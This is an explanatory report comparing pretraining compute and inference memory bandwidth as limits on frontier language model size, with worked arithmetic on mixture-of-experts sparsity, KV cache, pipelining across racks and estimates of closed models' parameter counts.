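# Whether pretraining compute or inference memory bandwidth will limit the size of frontier language models first

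## What model size means, and what training and serving require

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. Nearly all of the program consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training and leaves fixed afterwards. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Companies at the frontier, those with the most capable models, have increased this number over the years because larger models have generally predicted text better. Training and serving both limit how far they can increase it. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, requires more computation for larger models. After training, the company has to serve the model, which means running it for users on existing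 chips, fast enough that they will tolerate the wait.

Pretraining compute and serving speed each put a ceiling on model size, and the lower ceiling sets the limit. The question is which will be lower for the largest models of each year between 2026 and the early 2030s. Vladimir Nesov (2026) gives the fullest public year-by-year estimate in the forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031*. Nesov writes that a target speed limits how many parameters a company can serve on given hardware, but that models stay below that limit if pretraining compute is too scarce. Developers may also stop short of both ceilings because too few customers would pay for the largest model they could build. Some developers disclose the sizes of their models, but closed laboratories do not, so any figure for their models is an estimate or a rumour.

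### Active and total parameters

A model's size can mean its total parameters, which are all its weights, or its active parameters, which are the ones that process a single token. The compute and bandwidth ceilings apply to different counts. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so the two counts are equal. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward part with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Most of the weights are therefore unused for any given token.

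The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) discloses the full layout of one such model, though the model dates from December 2024 and is no longer near the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. Each layer after the first three has 256 routed experts, of which the router picks 8 for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so its sparsity, meaning total parameters divided by active ones, is about 18.

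That is lower than 256 divided by 8 because part of the model is used for every token regardless of routing. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives a layer-by-layer count that allows a rough check. The experts in one layer have 11.3 billion parameters, so the 58 layers with experts have about 656 billion, or 98% of the model. Each token passes through nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters in total. The remaining 14 billion parameters used per token are mostly attention weights, which are the same for all tokens.

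Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips, discusses DeepSeek-V3 in the lecture *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026). He uses round numbers of 37 billion active and 700 billion total parameters, a ratio of about 19, yet works with a sparsity of 8 because he recalls 32 active experts out of 256. His reasoning does not depend on this slip, but an estimate that used 8 as DeepSeek-V3's sparsity would be wrong by more than a factor of two.

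### What pretraining compute buys

The cost of training follows the active parameters. The standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is pretraining compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, that is, single additions or multiplications), N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error, and that takes about four more.

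DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed eighteen times as much compute to train on the same text.

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on a large model that sees little text or on a small one that sees a lot. The compute-optimal size is the parameter count that gives the lowest loss for that budget, loss being the measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for it by training more than 400 dense models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods fitted the results to a formula:

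L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. With C fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and the best split is the point where a small shift from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal in practice. If they are exactly equal, the condition reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), so the best ratio of tokens to parameters does not depend on the amount of compute. With that paper's illustrative values (B about 2.85 times A, α about 0.35), the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

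At that ratio, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so a model of 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion tokens and about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this model, Chinchilla, to test their result against Gopher, an earlier model that had used about the same compute on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-like questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. It also cost less to run because it had a quarter of the parameters.

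In this formula, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a hundred times more compute supports a model only ten times larger. A dense model with one trillion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. One with ten trillion needs about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP and 200 trillion tokens of text, which may be more usable text than exists.

These calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The largest models in the original experiments had 16 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in their data, which suggested they might be overestimating the best size at large budgets. Their models were also all dense. Sparse models seem to do best with more tokens per active parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, though only 22 per total parameter. A high ratio can also be partly deliberate. According to *Agentic Large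 Language Models* (2026), developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the optimum so that it costs less to run.

The pretraining ceiling is thus a point of diminishing returns. A company can train a model above the compute-optimal size on too few tokens, but the same compute could have produced a better model at a smaller size. GPT-3 and Gopher were both trained this way, with between one and two tokens per parameter.

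To compare this ceiling with the serving ceiling, we multiply active parameters by sparsity to get total parameters. Suppose a budget supports one trillion active parameters. The model then has 8 trillion total parameters at a sparsity of 8, and 30 trillion at a sparsity of 30. Nesov uses a sparsity of 8 for models up to 2027 and 30 from 2028. The arithmetic per token is the same at both sparsities, though the best number of training tokens may differ. A forecast of total size therefore depends as much on a guess about sparsity as on a forecast of compute.

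### Prefill and decode

Training processes many tokens at once. For most of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, each weight update used 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or some 63 million tokens. Because the text already exists, the chips can process many positions in parallel and use each weight on a large block of tokens every time they read it from memory.

The first phase of serving, prefill, resembles this. The model processes the user's whole prompt in parallel, and the limit is how fast the chips can calculate. In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer. Each new token depends on the one before it, so a request advances by one token per step, and the chips must read the weights again at every step. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a study of serving on Nvidia's H100 chip, describes prefill as compute-bound and decode as bound by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can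 read its memory. The two phases differ enough that DeepSeek-AI runs them on separate groups of chips, with at least 32 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) for prefill and at least 320 for decode.

Pope estimates that a typical AI chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one four-bit weight. If each weight read during decode serves only one token, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle almost all the time. The company therefore uses batching, running many users' requests through the model together so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. Pope estimates that the cost per token can be up to a thousand times higher without batching.

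Batching also explains why decode speed depends on total parameters and not just active ones. A single request needs only the experts that the router picks for it, but each request in a batch has its own selection. If the router spreads tokens evenly over DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts, a batch of 100 requests leaves only about 4% of a layer's experts unused, and a batch of 300 leaves practically none (calculated from 8 of 256 experts per token). With a large batch, the chips therefore have to read nearly the whole model at every step.

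### Memory

Besides the weights, the chips must read the KV cache. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones in the same request. To avoid recalculating the intermediate results for those earlier tokens at each step, the serving software stores them in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result). All requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own KV cache, which grows with the length of the text, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per request. *PRESERVE* (2025), a paper on serving across several chips, reports that the cache for long texts can match or exceed the weights in size and can take longer to read than the weights.

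Even in DeepSeek-V3, which was built to keep the cache small, the cache can take up as much memory as the weights. The model's attention compresses the cache to 576 numbers per token in each layer, while ordinary attention with the same dimensions would store 32,768. At two bytes per number, a request that fills the model's limit of 128,000 tokens still takes up about 9 gigabytes. About 75 such requests would use as much memory as all the weights do at one byte each.

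Both weights and cache sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. How much of it the weights take up depends on the number format. BF16, long a common choice, uses two bytes per weight, FP8 uses one and FP4 uses half a byte. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1,340 gigabytes in BF16, 671 in FP8 and 336 in FP4. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of HBM, so the model is slightly too large for it in FP8 but fits in FP4, with some 300 gigabytes left for the KV cache. Smaller formats are also faster to read, since halving the bytes halves the time. They are less precise, although DeepSeek-AI found in trials on two smaller models that training in FP8 kept the loss within 0.25% of the BF16 result. The format strongly affects the largest model that given hardware can serve, because the same memory holds twice as many parameters in FP4 as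 in FP8.

Dividing a chip's HBM capacity by its bandwidth gives the HBM read time, which is how long the chip needs to read all of its HBM once. Pope's example is Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, which has 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 20 terabytes per second, for a read time of roughly 15 milliseconds. An operator wants to fill the memory, because empty memory wastes money, and has no reason to read the same data twice in one decode step. A decode step therefore tends to last about as long as one full read.

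### Spreading a model over many chips

Frontier models do not fit on one chip, and how a company divides them among chips determines how fast they run. In a scale-up system, a network connects a group of chips closely enough that they can work on one layer together. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, had eight GPUs in such a group, and the Blackwell generation has 72, which fill a rack. Pope's rule of thumb is that connections leaving the rack are about eight times slower than those within it.

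Within the group, mixture-of-experts models usually use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. For example, a model with 256 experts could use 64 of the GPUs in a 72-GPU rack, with four experts on each. Depending on the router's choices, any chip may have to send a token to any other, and the results have to come back before the next layer can begin. Splitting one layer across two racks would send about half of this traffic over the slow connection. Operators therefore prefer to keep each layer inside one scale-up system, but there are exceptions. DeepSeek-AI's decode groups of 320 GPUs span 40 servers and send tokens between them over the slower network. Nesov acknowledges this exception and guesses that the design compromises it requires would not suit the largest models.

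Pipelining also lets a model outgrow a single rack, by splitting its layers in order across several scale-up systems. Much less data has to move between systems than within one, so the slower network between them is fast enough. A pipeline of four racks can hold four times as many weights as one rack, but it does not read them any faster for a given request, because each token must pass through the racks in turn and the reading times add up. By contrast, when 72 chips in one scale-up system share a layer, they all read their portions at the same time. Pope says pipelining solves the problem of capacity, while larger scale-up systems help with bandwidth.

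The serving ceiling follows from the target speed, which fixes how long one step may take. The step time limits how many systems can be in the pipeline, and the memory of those systems limits the total parameters. Speculative decoding raises this ceiling somewhat. A quick method drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so one step can yield more than one token.

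### Why the serving ceiling is soft

A model above the serving ceiling still runs, but it generates tokens more slowly. If weights fill half the memory of each Rubin system, reading them takes about 7 milliseconds per system. With four systems in the pipeline, each step takes about 29 milliseconds, which gives each request about 35 tokens per second without speculative decoding. A model twice as large needs eight systems and generates about 17 tokens per second. These estimates leave out the KV cache, the network and the arithmetic, all of which slow generation further.

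A company can recover part of the lost speed by putting fewer requests in each batch. This leaves less KV cache to read per step but spreads the cost of the weights over fewer customers. Nesov therefore calls his limits soft upper bounds and describes a model that exceeds them as "slow and expensive". His limits assume 80 tokens per second for each request, with speculative decoding tripling the speed. A company whose customers would accept 40 tokens per second could serve a larger model on the same racks.

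## The view that serving hardware sets the limit

On this view, the largest models that companies sell are about as large as their serving hardware can run at an acceptable speed, and they grow when that hardware improves. The view rests partly on a calculation of the minimum time for a decode step, which increases with total parameters and decreases with the number of chips that can read them at once. It also rests on when larger models appeared. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly had more than a trillion parameters, yet much larger models seem to have become common only around the start of 2026, soon after 72-GPU racks came into use. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted Reiner Pope's lecture in April 2026, asked whether companies had been waiting for racks with enough memory. Pope replied that larger scale-up systems were "a huge unlock", but he then argued that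 their bandwidth matters more than their memory.

Pope's company makes AI chips and Patel has invested in it, so both have a financial interest in hardware being seen as important. But the calculation needs only chip specifications and simple arithmetic, so anyone can repeat it.

### The shortest possible decode step

In each decode step, the chips do arithmetic with the weights and read data from memory. They can do both at once, so the step lasts at least as long as the slower of the two. Pope writes this as a lower bound:

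t ≥ max( B × N_active / F , (N_total × w + B × L × k) / W )

In the compute term, B is the number of requests in the batch, N_active is the number of active parameters, and F is the number of multiply-adds the chips can do per second. In the memory term, N_total is the total number of parameters, w is the bytes per weight, L is the average number of tokens per request, k is the bytes of KV cache per token, and W is the memory bandwidth. The bound leaves out network delays and the arithmetic of attention, so real steps take longer.

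A smaller batch shortens the step, but the chips still have to read the weights, which takes N_total × w / W however few requests share the step. This is the minimum step time on given hardware, and a customer cannot reduce it by paying more. Speculative decoding avoids this limit on generation speed because it can produce several tokens per step. A sparse model can also take less time per step if the batch is so small that some experts go unused, but each token then costs far more.

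Companies do not seem to run their ordinary service at this floor. Patel points to coding products with a fast mode that streams tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Pope attributes this difference mainly to smaller batches. If a company runs both modes on the same hardware and drafts tokens in the same way, reading the weights can take at most 40% of an ordinary step. The company could then serve a larger model at the ordinary speed, but at a higher cost per token.

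### How large the batch has to be

A larger batch lowers the cost per token until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading and further requests lengthen the step. Pope finds this balance by leaving out the KV cache and setting the two times equal:

N_total / R = B × N_active / F

Here R is the number of weights the chips can read per second. Rearranged, this gives

B = (F / R) × (N_total / N_active)

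The last fraction is the sparsity, and F / R is Pope's figure of about 300 multiplications per four-bit weight read. Nesov's figures for Nvidia's GB200 give a similar ratio of about 310, since each compute die can do 2.5 × 10^15 four-bit multiplications per second and read 4 terabytes, or 8 × 10^12 weights, in the same time. Pope says the ratio has stayed fairly stable since Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 because arithmetic speed and bandwidth have both improved.

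The batch should therefore be about 300 times the sparsity, or 2,400 requests at a sparsity of 8 and about 5,400 at DeepSeek-V3's true sparsity of 18. Pope says operators use batches two or three times larger in practice because real hardware falls short of its rated performance. Reading the KV cache raises the number further, since it leaves less bandwidth for the weights.

The rule depends on a model's sparsity but not on its size. A model with ten trillion parameters needs no more simultaneous requests than an equally sparse one with a trillion, and large companies receive plenty. Pope calculates that a system with 2,000 requests per batch and about 64 steps per second produces some 128,000 tokens per second. He recalls announcements that put Google's Gemini at hundreds of millions of tokens per second worldwide, about a thousand times as many.

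This is why a company might build models right up to the serving ceiling. If it doubles the number of experts but keeps the active parameters fixed, the chips have to read twice as many weights, but doubling the batch size spreads those reads over twice as many requests. On this analysis, Pope calls extra sparsity "a pure win" as long as there are enough users to fill the batch, although it also takes up memory. Nesov similarly argues that most of the cost of serving comes from active parameters and the KV cache, so a company has little reason to keep total parameters far below the point where they make the model slow.

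Prices offer some evidence that memory bandwidth limits decode. Pope recalls that companies charge three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. During prefill, many tokens share each read of memory, so if prices follow costs, the difference reflects the time that decode spends reading memory. Prices alone are not enough to tell whether the chips are mostly reading weights or cache. With a full batch, reading the weights takes little time per token, and most of the reading is of the cache. Bandwidth then limits the length of text more than the size of the model.

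Another of Pope's inferences from prices complicates this one. Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens, and Pope takes that length as roughly the point where reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. Arithmetic would then limit shorter requests in a full batch, and their output tokens should cost little more than input tokens. Either batches are smaller than the rule recommends or prices are a poor guide to costs.

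### Capacity and bandwidth

A model with ten trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes in FP4. The weights alone need a pipeline of eight H100 servers, and the KV cache requires additional memory.

Each H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so the whole server can read about 27. The reading times in a pipeline add up, so reading the 5 terabytes of weights takes about 187 milliseconds whether the company uses eight servers or eighty. That allows about five steps per second, or 16 tokens per second if speculative decoding triples the speed.

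The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack can each read 8 terabytes per second, or 576 terabytes per second combined, so the rack can read the same weights in about 9 milliseconds. That is about 21 times as fast as the server. Faster memory in each GPU accounts for a factor of 2.4, and having more GPUs in the scale-up system accounts for the remaining factor of nine.

Pope also works out what a pipeline does to the memory needed on each GPU:

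m = (N_total × w + B × L × k) / (E × P)

E is the number of GPUs in one scale-up system and P is the number of systems in the pipeline. To keep every system busy, the operator needs P groups of requests in progress at once, so B equals P times the size of one group. P then cancels out of the cache term, so a longer pipeline reduces the weights on each GPU but not the cache. Pope says two stages are often enough to make the weights a minor part of memory, after which further stages bring little benefit.

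In a pipeline, each layer sends a token to all its chosen experts within the rack and collects their results, but only one copy has to move to the next rack. Pope estimates that with eight chosen experts and one layer per rack, the network inside a rack carries 16 times as much data as the connection between racks. It is only eight times as fast, so the connection between racks has enough bandwidth to keep up. Each move between racks also adds a delay, which Pope guesses is a few milliseconds, though he says he could be wrong by a factor of ten. Four stages might lengthen a step from 20 to 30 milliseconds.

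Pope concludes that a rack's memory capacity should not limit how many parameters a company can serve. A trillion parameters need a terabyte or less, and a Blackwell rack has tens of terabytes, which he describes as a large surplus. Older servers lacked the bandwidth to read a large model quickly.

DeepSeek-AI got around this limit on the older hardware by decoding on groups of 320 GPUs, whose combined bandwidth of more than 1,000 terabytes per second exceeds that of a GB200 rack. This adds delay, because each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers has to send tokens between servers and collect the results. Each token therefore requires 116 exchanges, and every tenth of a millisecond of delay per exchange adds about 12 milliseconds to each decoding step. Closed laboratories have not disclosed whether they used such groups. If they did, eight-GPU servers limited them less than the calculation above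 suggests.

Slow decode also makes a model harder to train. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task through decode, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Nesov argues that a model too large for the available scale-up systems is therefore inefficient to train this way, even if few customers will use it. Companies began to use reinforcement learning heavily in 2025, which has given them another reason to prefer models that fit their hardware.

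### What is known about the sizes of closed models

Testing this view against the record requires knowing the sizes of closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), the only recent attempt to measure them on a common scale, estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly.

Li reasons that a model can work out the answer to a logic puzzle but has to store the founding year of a minor museum, and storing facts takes parameters. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li gave it to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. A closed model's size can then be estimated from its accuracy using the same relationship. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters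 did, which makes the test relevant to the serving ceiling because that ceiling applies to total parameters.

The results are very sensitive to how Li scores the answers. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, who give only their first names, reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* (2026). They found that the code deducted marks for wrong answers but raised any negative tier score to zero, although Li's paper said it did not. This lifted the scores of small models, which flattened the line and inflated every estimate beyond the line's upper end. They also judged 131 questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. They do not present this as the true size, and they take such a large change as a sign that the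 method is unreliable.

Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters, so every estimate at the frontier is an extrapolation. A difference of five percentage points in accuracy doubles or halves the estimate, and a model that often declines to answer loses points for facts it may know. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 540 billion for 4.7 and 240 billion for 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

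The figure of ten trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has even less support. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, traces it to a report on the website Geeky Gadgets and notes that no statement from Anthropic supports it. Nesov also arrives at ten trillion for a large model of 2026, but he calculates it from a guess at the training compute and an assumed sparsity of 8, not from a measurement of Mythos, so it does not confirm the rumour. The same round number circulated on forums for GPT-6 before its release.

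| Model | Total parameters | Basis | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | Developer's disclosure | High |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Known size of an open model | High |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | Widely repeated rumour | Low to moderate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 3 trillion | Figure given by Nesov | Low to moderate |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6 to 8 trillion | Nesov's inferences, chiefly from assumed compute | Low |
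| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | Li, from factual recall | Low, order of magnitude only |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | Li, from factual recall | Low, order of magnitude only |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 10 trillion | Unconfirmed press report | Very low |

### From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

GPT-4 was already large for the hardware of its day. Its rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters were about 40% more than the 1.3 trillion that Nesov calculates as the limit for a pipeline of two H100 servers at 80 tokens per second. Nesov points out that speed mattered less then because models did not yet write long chains of reasoning before they answered. OpenAI evidently found users for a model above this limit, which supports treating the limit as soft.

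The view fits 2024 best. Nesov estimates that the compute available for that year's models called for about 4.2 trillion total parameters at a sparsity of 8, more than three times what H100 or H200 servers could run at his target speed. The models that followed GPT-4 appear to have been smaller. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 65.4% on Li's questions against 68.6% for GPT-4, and Li's line puts GPT-4 at about 1.6 times the size of GPT-4o. But the same line gives GPT-4 only about 600 billion parameters, a third of the rumoured figure, so the comparison is rough.

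Under Nesov's assumptions, a model with 4.2 trillion parameters in FP4, served on H100s in 2024, would have needed about 78 milliseconds to read the weights and another 12 for the cache. If speculative decoding tripled the speed, each user would have received about 33 tokens per second, a little over 40% of the target. In FP8, the rate would have fallen to about 18. A company could have sold such a model, but it would have seemed slow beside competing models, and reinforcement learning on it would also have been slow.

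Open models provide the firmest evidence from this period because their sizes are public. Nesov observes that Chinese developers have tended to build sparse models of around a trillion parameters, about the size that eight-GPU servers can serve. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is the largest of the open models that Li used. But these developers also have less pretraining compute than the American laboratories, which Nesov gives as another plausible reason for their models' small active parameter counts. The pattern therefore does not isolate the effect of serving hardware.

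GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the clearest case of a model that may have been released before the hardware suited to it. Nesov guesses that it has about 7.2 trillion total parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes in FP4. OpenAI didn't yet have enough GB200 racks, so Nesov supposes that the company served it on older-format servers, each with eight B200 GPUs of the same generation. Five of these servers have about 7.7 terabytes of memory in total, and the weights fill 47% of it. Reading all of one server's memory takes 24 milliseconds, so reading the weights in all five in turn takes about 56 milliseconds. Each server also reads the fifth of its cache that belongs to the requests passing through it, which adds about 13 milliseconds over the whole pipeline.

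A full step therefore takes just under 70 milliseconds, so a user would get at most 44 tokens per second, even with speculative decoding at three tokens per step. A single GB200 rack could read the same weights in about 6 milliseconds. Nesov adds that if GPT-4.5 ran faster than his bound before the racks were available, it was probably smaller than he supposes.

Later events fit this view less well. In late 2025, Nesov expected OpenAI to release a version of GPT-4.5 with extensive reinforcement learning once it had enough racks to serve it. By the middle of 2026 no such version had appeared, and Nesov had no explanation. If the lack of racks had been the only obstacle, OpenAI should have returned to the model when the racks arrived. According to one rumour, the original training run went wrong. If so, we can learn little about hardware from the episode.

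Other companies also went past the ceiling in 2025. Nesov gives xAI's Grok 4, released that July, three trillion total parameters, and says that xAI had not had 72-GPU racks for long. That is more than twice his ceiling for H100 or H200 servers, although by the same method two B200 servers could just hold it. Li's estimates also suggest that models became larger than GPT-4 before the racks were common. Li puts GPT-4.1, o3 and Grok-3, all from the first half of 2025, at a little over two trillion parameters, and OpenAI's later releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 at roughly half that or less. The intervals are wide enough that the models could fall in almost any order of size, but the estimates do not show a jump when the new hardware arrived.

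### Larger models on 72-GPU racks

The models of 2026 appear to be larger. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 is much larger than every earlier OpenAI model and that Claude Fable 5 is the largest of the other companies' models. The timing fits the view that serving hardware sets the limit, since companies were by then installing GB200 racks in large numbers, and Google's and Amazon's own chips also offered Anthropic large scale-up systems. But the lower end of Li's interval for GPT-5.5 is below the rumoured size of GPT-4, so the increase is likely but not certain.

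These models are probably not close to the new ceiling, as they should be if hardware had limited their growth. Nesov calculates a 2026 ceiling of 20 to 27 trillion total parameters, depending on the version of the rack. Even the rumoured ten trillion would be half of that or less, and Li's estimates would be under a quarter. Nesov concludes that serving hardware does not limit the largest models of 2026, provided that companies accept a sparsity of 8.

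In late 2025 he expected Nvidia's racks to limit companies to models below 30 trillion parameters until 2028 or 2029. He later estimated that the limit would pass that level in 2027, because faster memory makes longer pipelines practical.

A commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* gives a different version of the hardware argument. The commenter says companies have been able to train models with many total parameters and few active ones for some time. The growth in 2026 is in active parameters, which could increase only once companies had enough large scale-up systems internally to run reinforcement learning on such models. The commenter infers that Mythos has about five times as many active parameters because its price is about five times as high. Price is weak evidence, however. Nesov says Mythos 5 costs only twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6, and he guesses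 that it has at most twice the active parameters.

### Other explanations for the same record

Companies may have kept their models small in 2024 and 2025 because small models are cheaper to run, even where the hardware could have served larger ones fast enough. A rough calculation by Pope suggests this. He guesses that frontier models have around 100 billion active parameters and train on 100 to 200 trillion tokens, which is 50 to 100 times the compute-optimal number for dense models. The minimum decode time would not force a company to train so few active parameters on so many tokens, because it depends on total parameters, while active parameters mainly affect the cost of arithmetic. Pope's inputs are guesses and hearsay, so the calculation shows only that cost could explain the small models without a bandwidth limit.

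Better returns from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, could also explain the pause in growth. Reinforcement learning gave large improvements from 2024 on, and a company could apply it to a model it already had. Nesov suspects that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's pretraining run for o3 and later for GPT-5.1. Li has some evidence on such reuse, since models with the same underlying weights tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts. GPT-5 and its Pro version gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong, but the share was below 10% for each pair of consecutive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Li takes the low shares as a sign of separate training runs. If so, OpenAI kept pretraining new models and chose not to make them much larger. However, some of these comparisons rest on as few as 11 questions.

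This explanation is hard to separate from the hardware view, since reinforcement learning relies on fast decoding and so favours models that suit the available servers. Google is the best comparison. According to Pope, it had very large scale-up systems long before Nvidia did. If eight-GPU servers held the other labs back, Google should have had larger models sooner. If post-training simply gave better results, Google would have had the same reason as everyone else to keep its models small. Li estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, has 3.0 trillion parameters, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and Grok-4. The hardware view predicts this order, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Pope also finds it hard to separate the effect of Google's hardware from that of its model designs.

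A shortage of training text is the weakest of these explanations for the small models of 2024. By Nesov's figures, making full use of that year's compute required about 64 trillion tokens, well below the 200 trillion he assumes were available. A shortage would also tend to make models larger, since a company with fixed compute and too little text can use the spare compute on more active parameters. It could explain small models only if companies left the spare compute unused.

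Better evidence could come from speed, which anyone with access to a model can measure. If a model streams v tokens per second to each user and produces s tokens per step, its step can last no longer than s / v seconds, and the chips must read the weights within that time. This gives an upper limit on size:

N_total × w ≤ W × s / v

At 80 tokens per second and three tokens accepted per step, the limit in FP4 is about two trillion parameters on H100 servers and 43 trillion on GB200 racks, before allowing for the cache. Outsiders could calculate the limit for a company's model if the company disclosed only its hardware and how many tokens the model accepts per step. If the company also disclosed the model's size, a size close to the limit would support the hardware view, and one far below it would point to cost, post-training or pretraining compute.

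## The view that pretraining compute sets the limit from 2028

Nesov's post, from about June 2026, applies a speed limit of this kind to racks that Nvidia has planned but not yet delivered. For each year from 2023 to 2031, he estimates the largest model that the year's hardware could serve at 80 tokens per second and the compute-optimal size for the year's largest pretraining run. He concludes that pretraining compute sets the limit from 2028, because that year's racks will have room for larger models than anyone can train well. The estimate needs only a few formulas, so readers can redo it with other inputs.

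### How many racks a request can pass through

If speculative decoding produces three tokens per step, generating 80 tokens per second for a request takes about 27 steps per second. Each step can therefore last at most 37.5 milliseconds, during which the request has to pass through every system in the pipeline.

As a rule of thumb, Nesov assumes that weights fill half of the HBM and the KV cache fills the other half. While the weights take up more memory than the cache, adding requests lowers the cost per token quickly. After that, each new request adds so much cache that the saving is small.

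Let T be the HBM read time and P the number of systems in the pipeline. Reading the weights takes T/2 in each system, or P × T/2 in total. Each system reads only 1/P of its cache for the requests passing through it, so over the whole pipeline the cache adds T/2 regardless of length. The limit is then

(P + 1) × T / 2 ≤ 37.5 ms

which means that P + 1 can be at most 75 milliseconds divided by T.

In a GB200 rack, an HBM stack has eight 3-gigabyte memory dies, 24 gigabytes in total, and the chip reads it at 1 terabyte per second. T, the time to read the whole stack, is therefore 24 milliseconds. Since 75 divided by 24 is 3.1, the pipeline can have two racks.

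Each Rubin stack holds 36 gigabytes, but the chip reads it at 2.75 terabytes per second, so T falls to 13 milliseconds. Dividing 75 by 13 gives 5.8, which allows four racks. Pope's rounder figure of 15 milliseconds for Rubin also gives four racks. For the first version of Feynman, which Nvidia plans for 2028, Nesov guesses 64 gigabytes and 4 terabytes per second per stack. T would then be 16 milliseconds, which allows three systems.

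### How many parameters those racks can hold

The serving ceiling is the number of weights that fit in half of the pipeline's memory:

N_total = P × M / (2 × w)

M is the HBM capacity of one scale-up system, and w is again the bytes per weight. In FP4, the parameter count therefore equals the pipeline's total HBM in bytes.

Two GB200 racks with 13.8 terabytes each can serve a model with 27.6 trillion parameters, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion. Four Rubin racks with 20.7 terabytes each can serve 83 trillion. Nvidia designed Rubin Ultra, the next version, for a larger rack called Kyber, which has 144 GPU packages instead of 72. Nesov expects a Kyber rack to have about 110.6 terabytes and a read time of 13 milliseconds, so four of them could serve 442 trillion parameters. For Feynman, he expects scale-up systems of eight Kyber racks, with about 590 terabytes per system. Three such systems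 could serve about 1,700 trillion parameters.

Under these rules, extra memory does not raise the ceiling unless bandwidth also increases. Nvidia announced 1,024 gigabytes for each Rubin Ultra package, while Nesov assumes 768 because he expects shorter stacks. At the announced size, a rack would have 147 terabytes of memory, which would take 16 to 18 milliseconds to read. The pipeline could then have only three racks, and the ceiling would still be 442 trillion.

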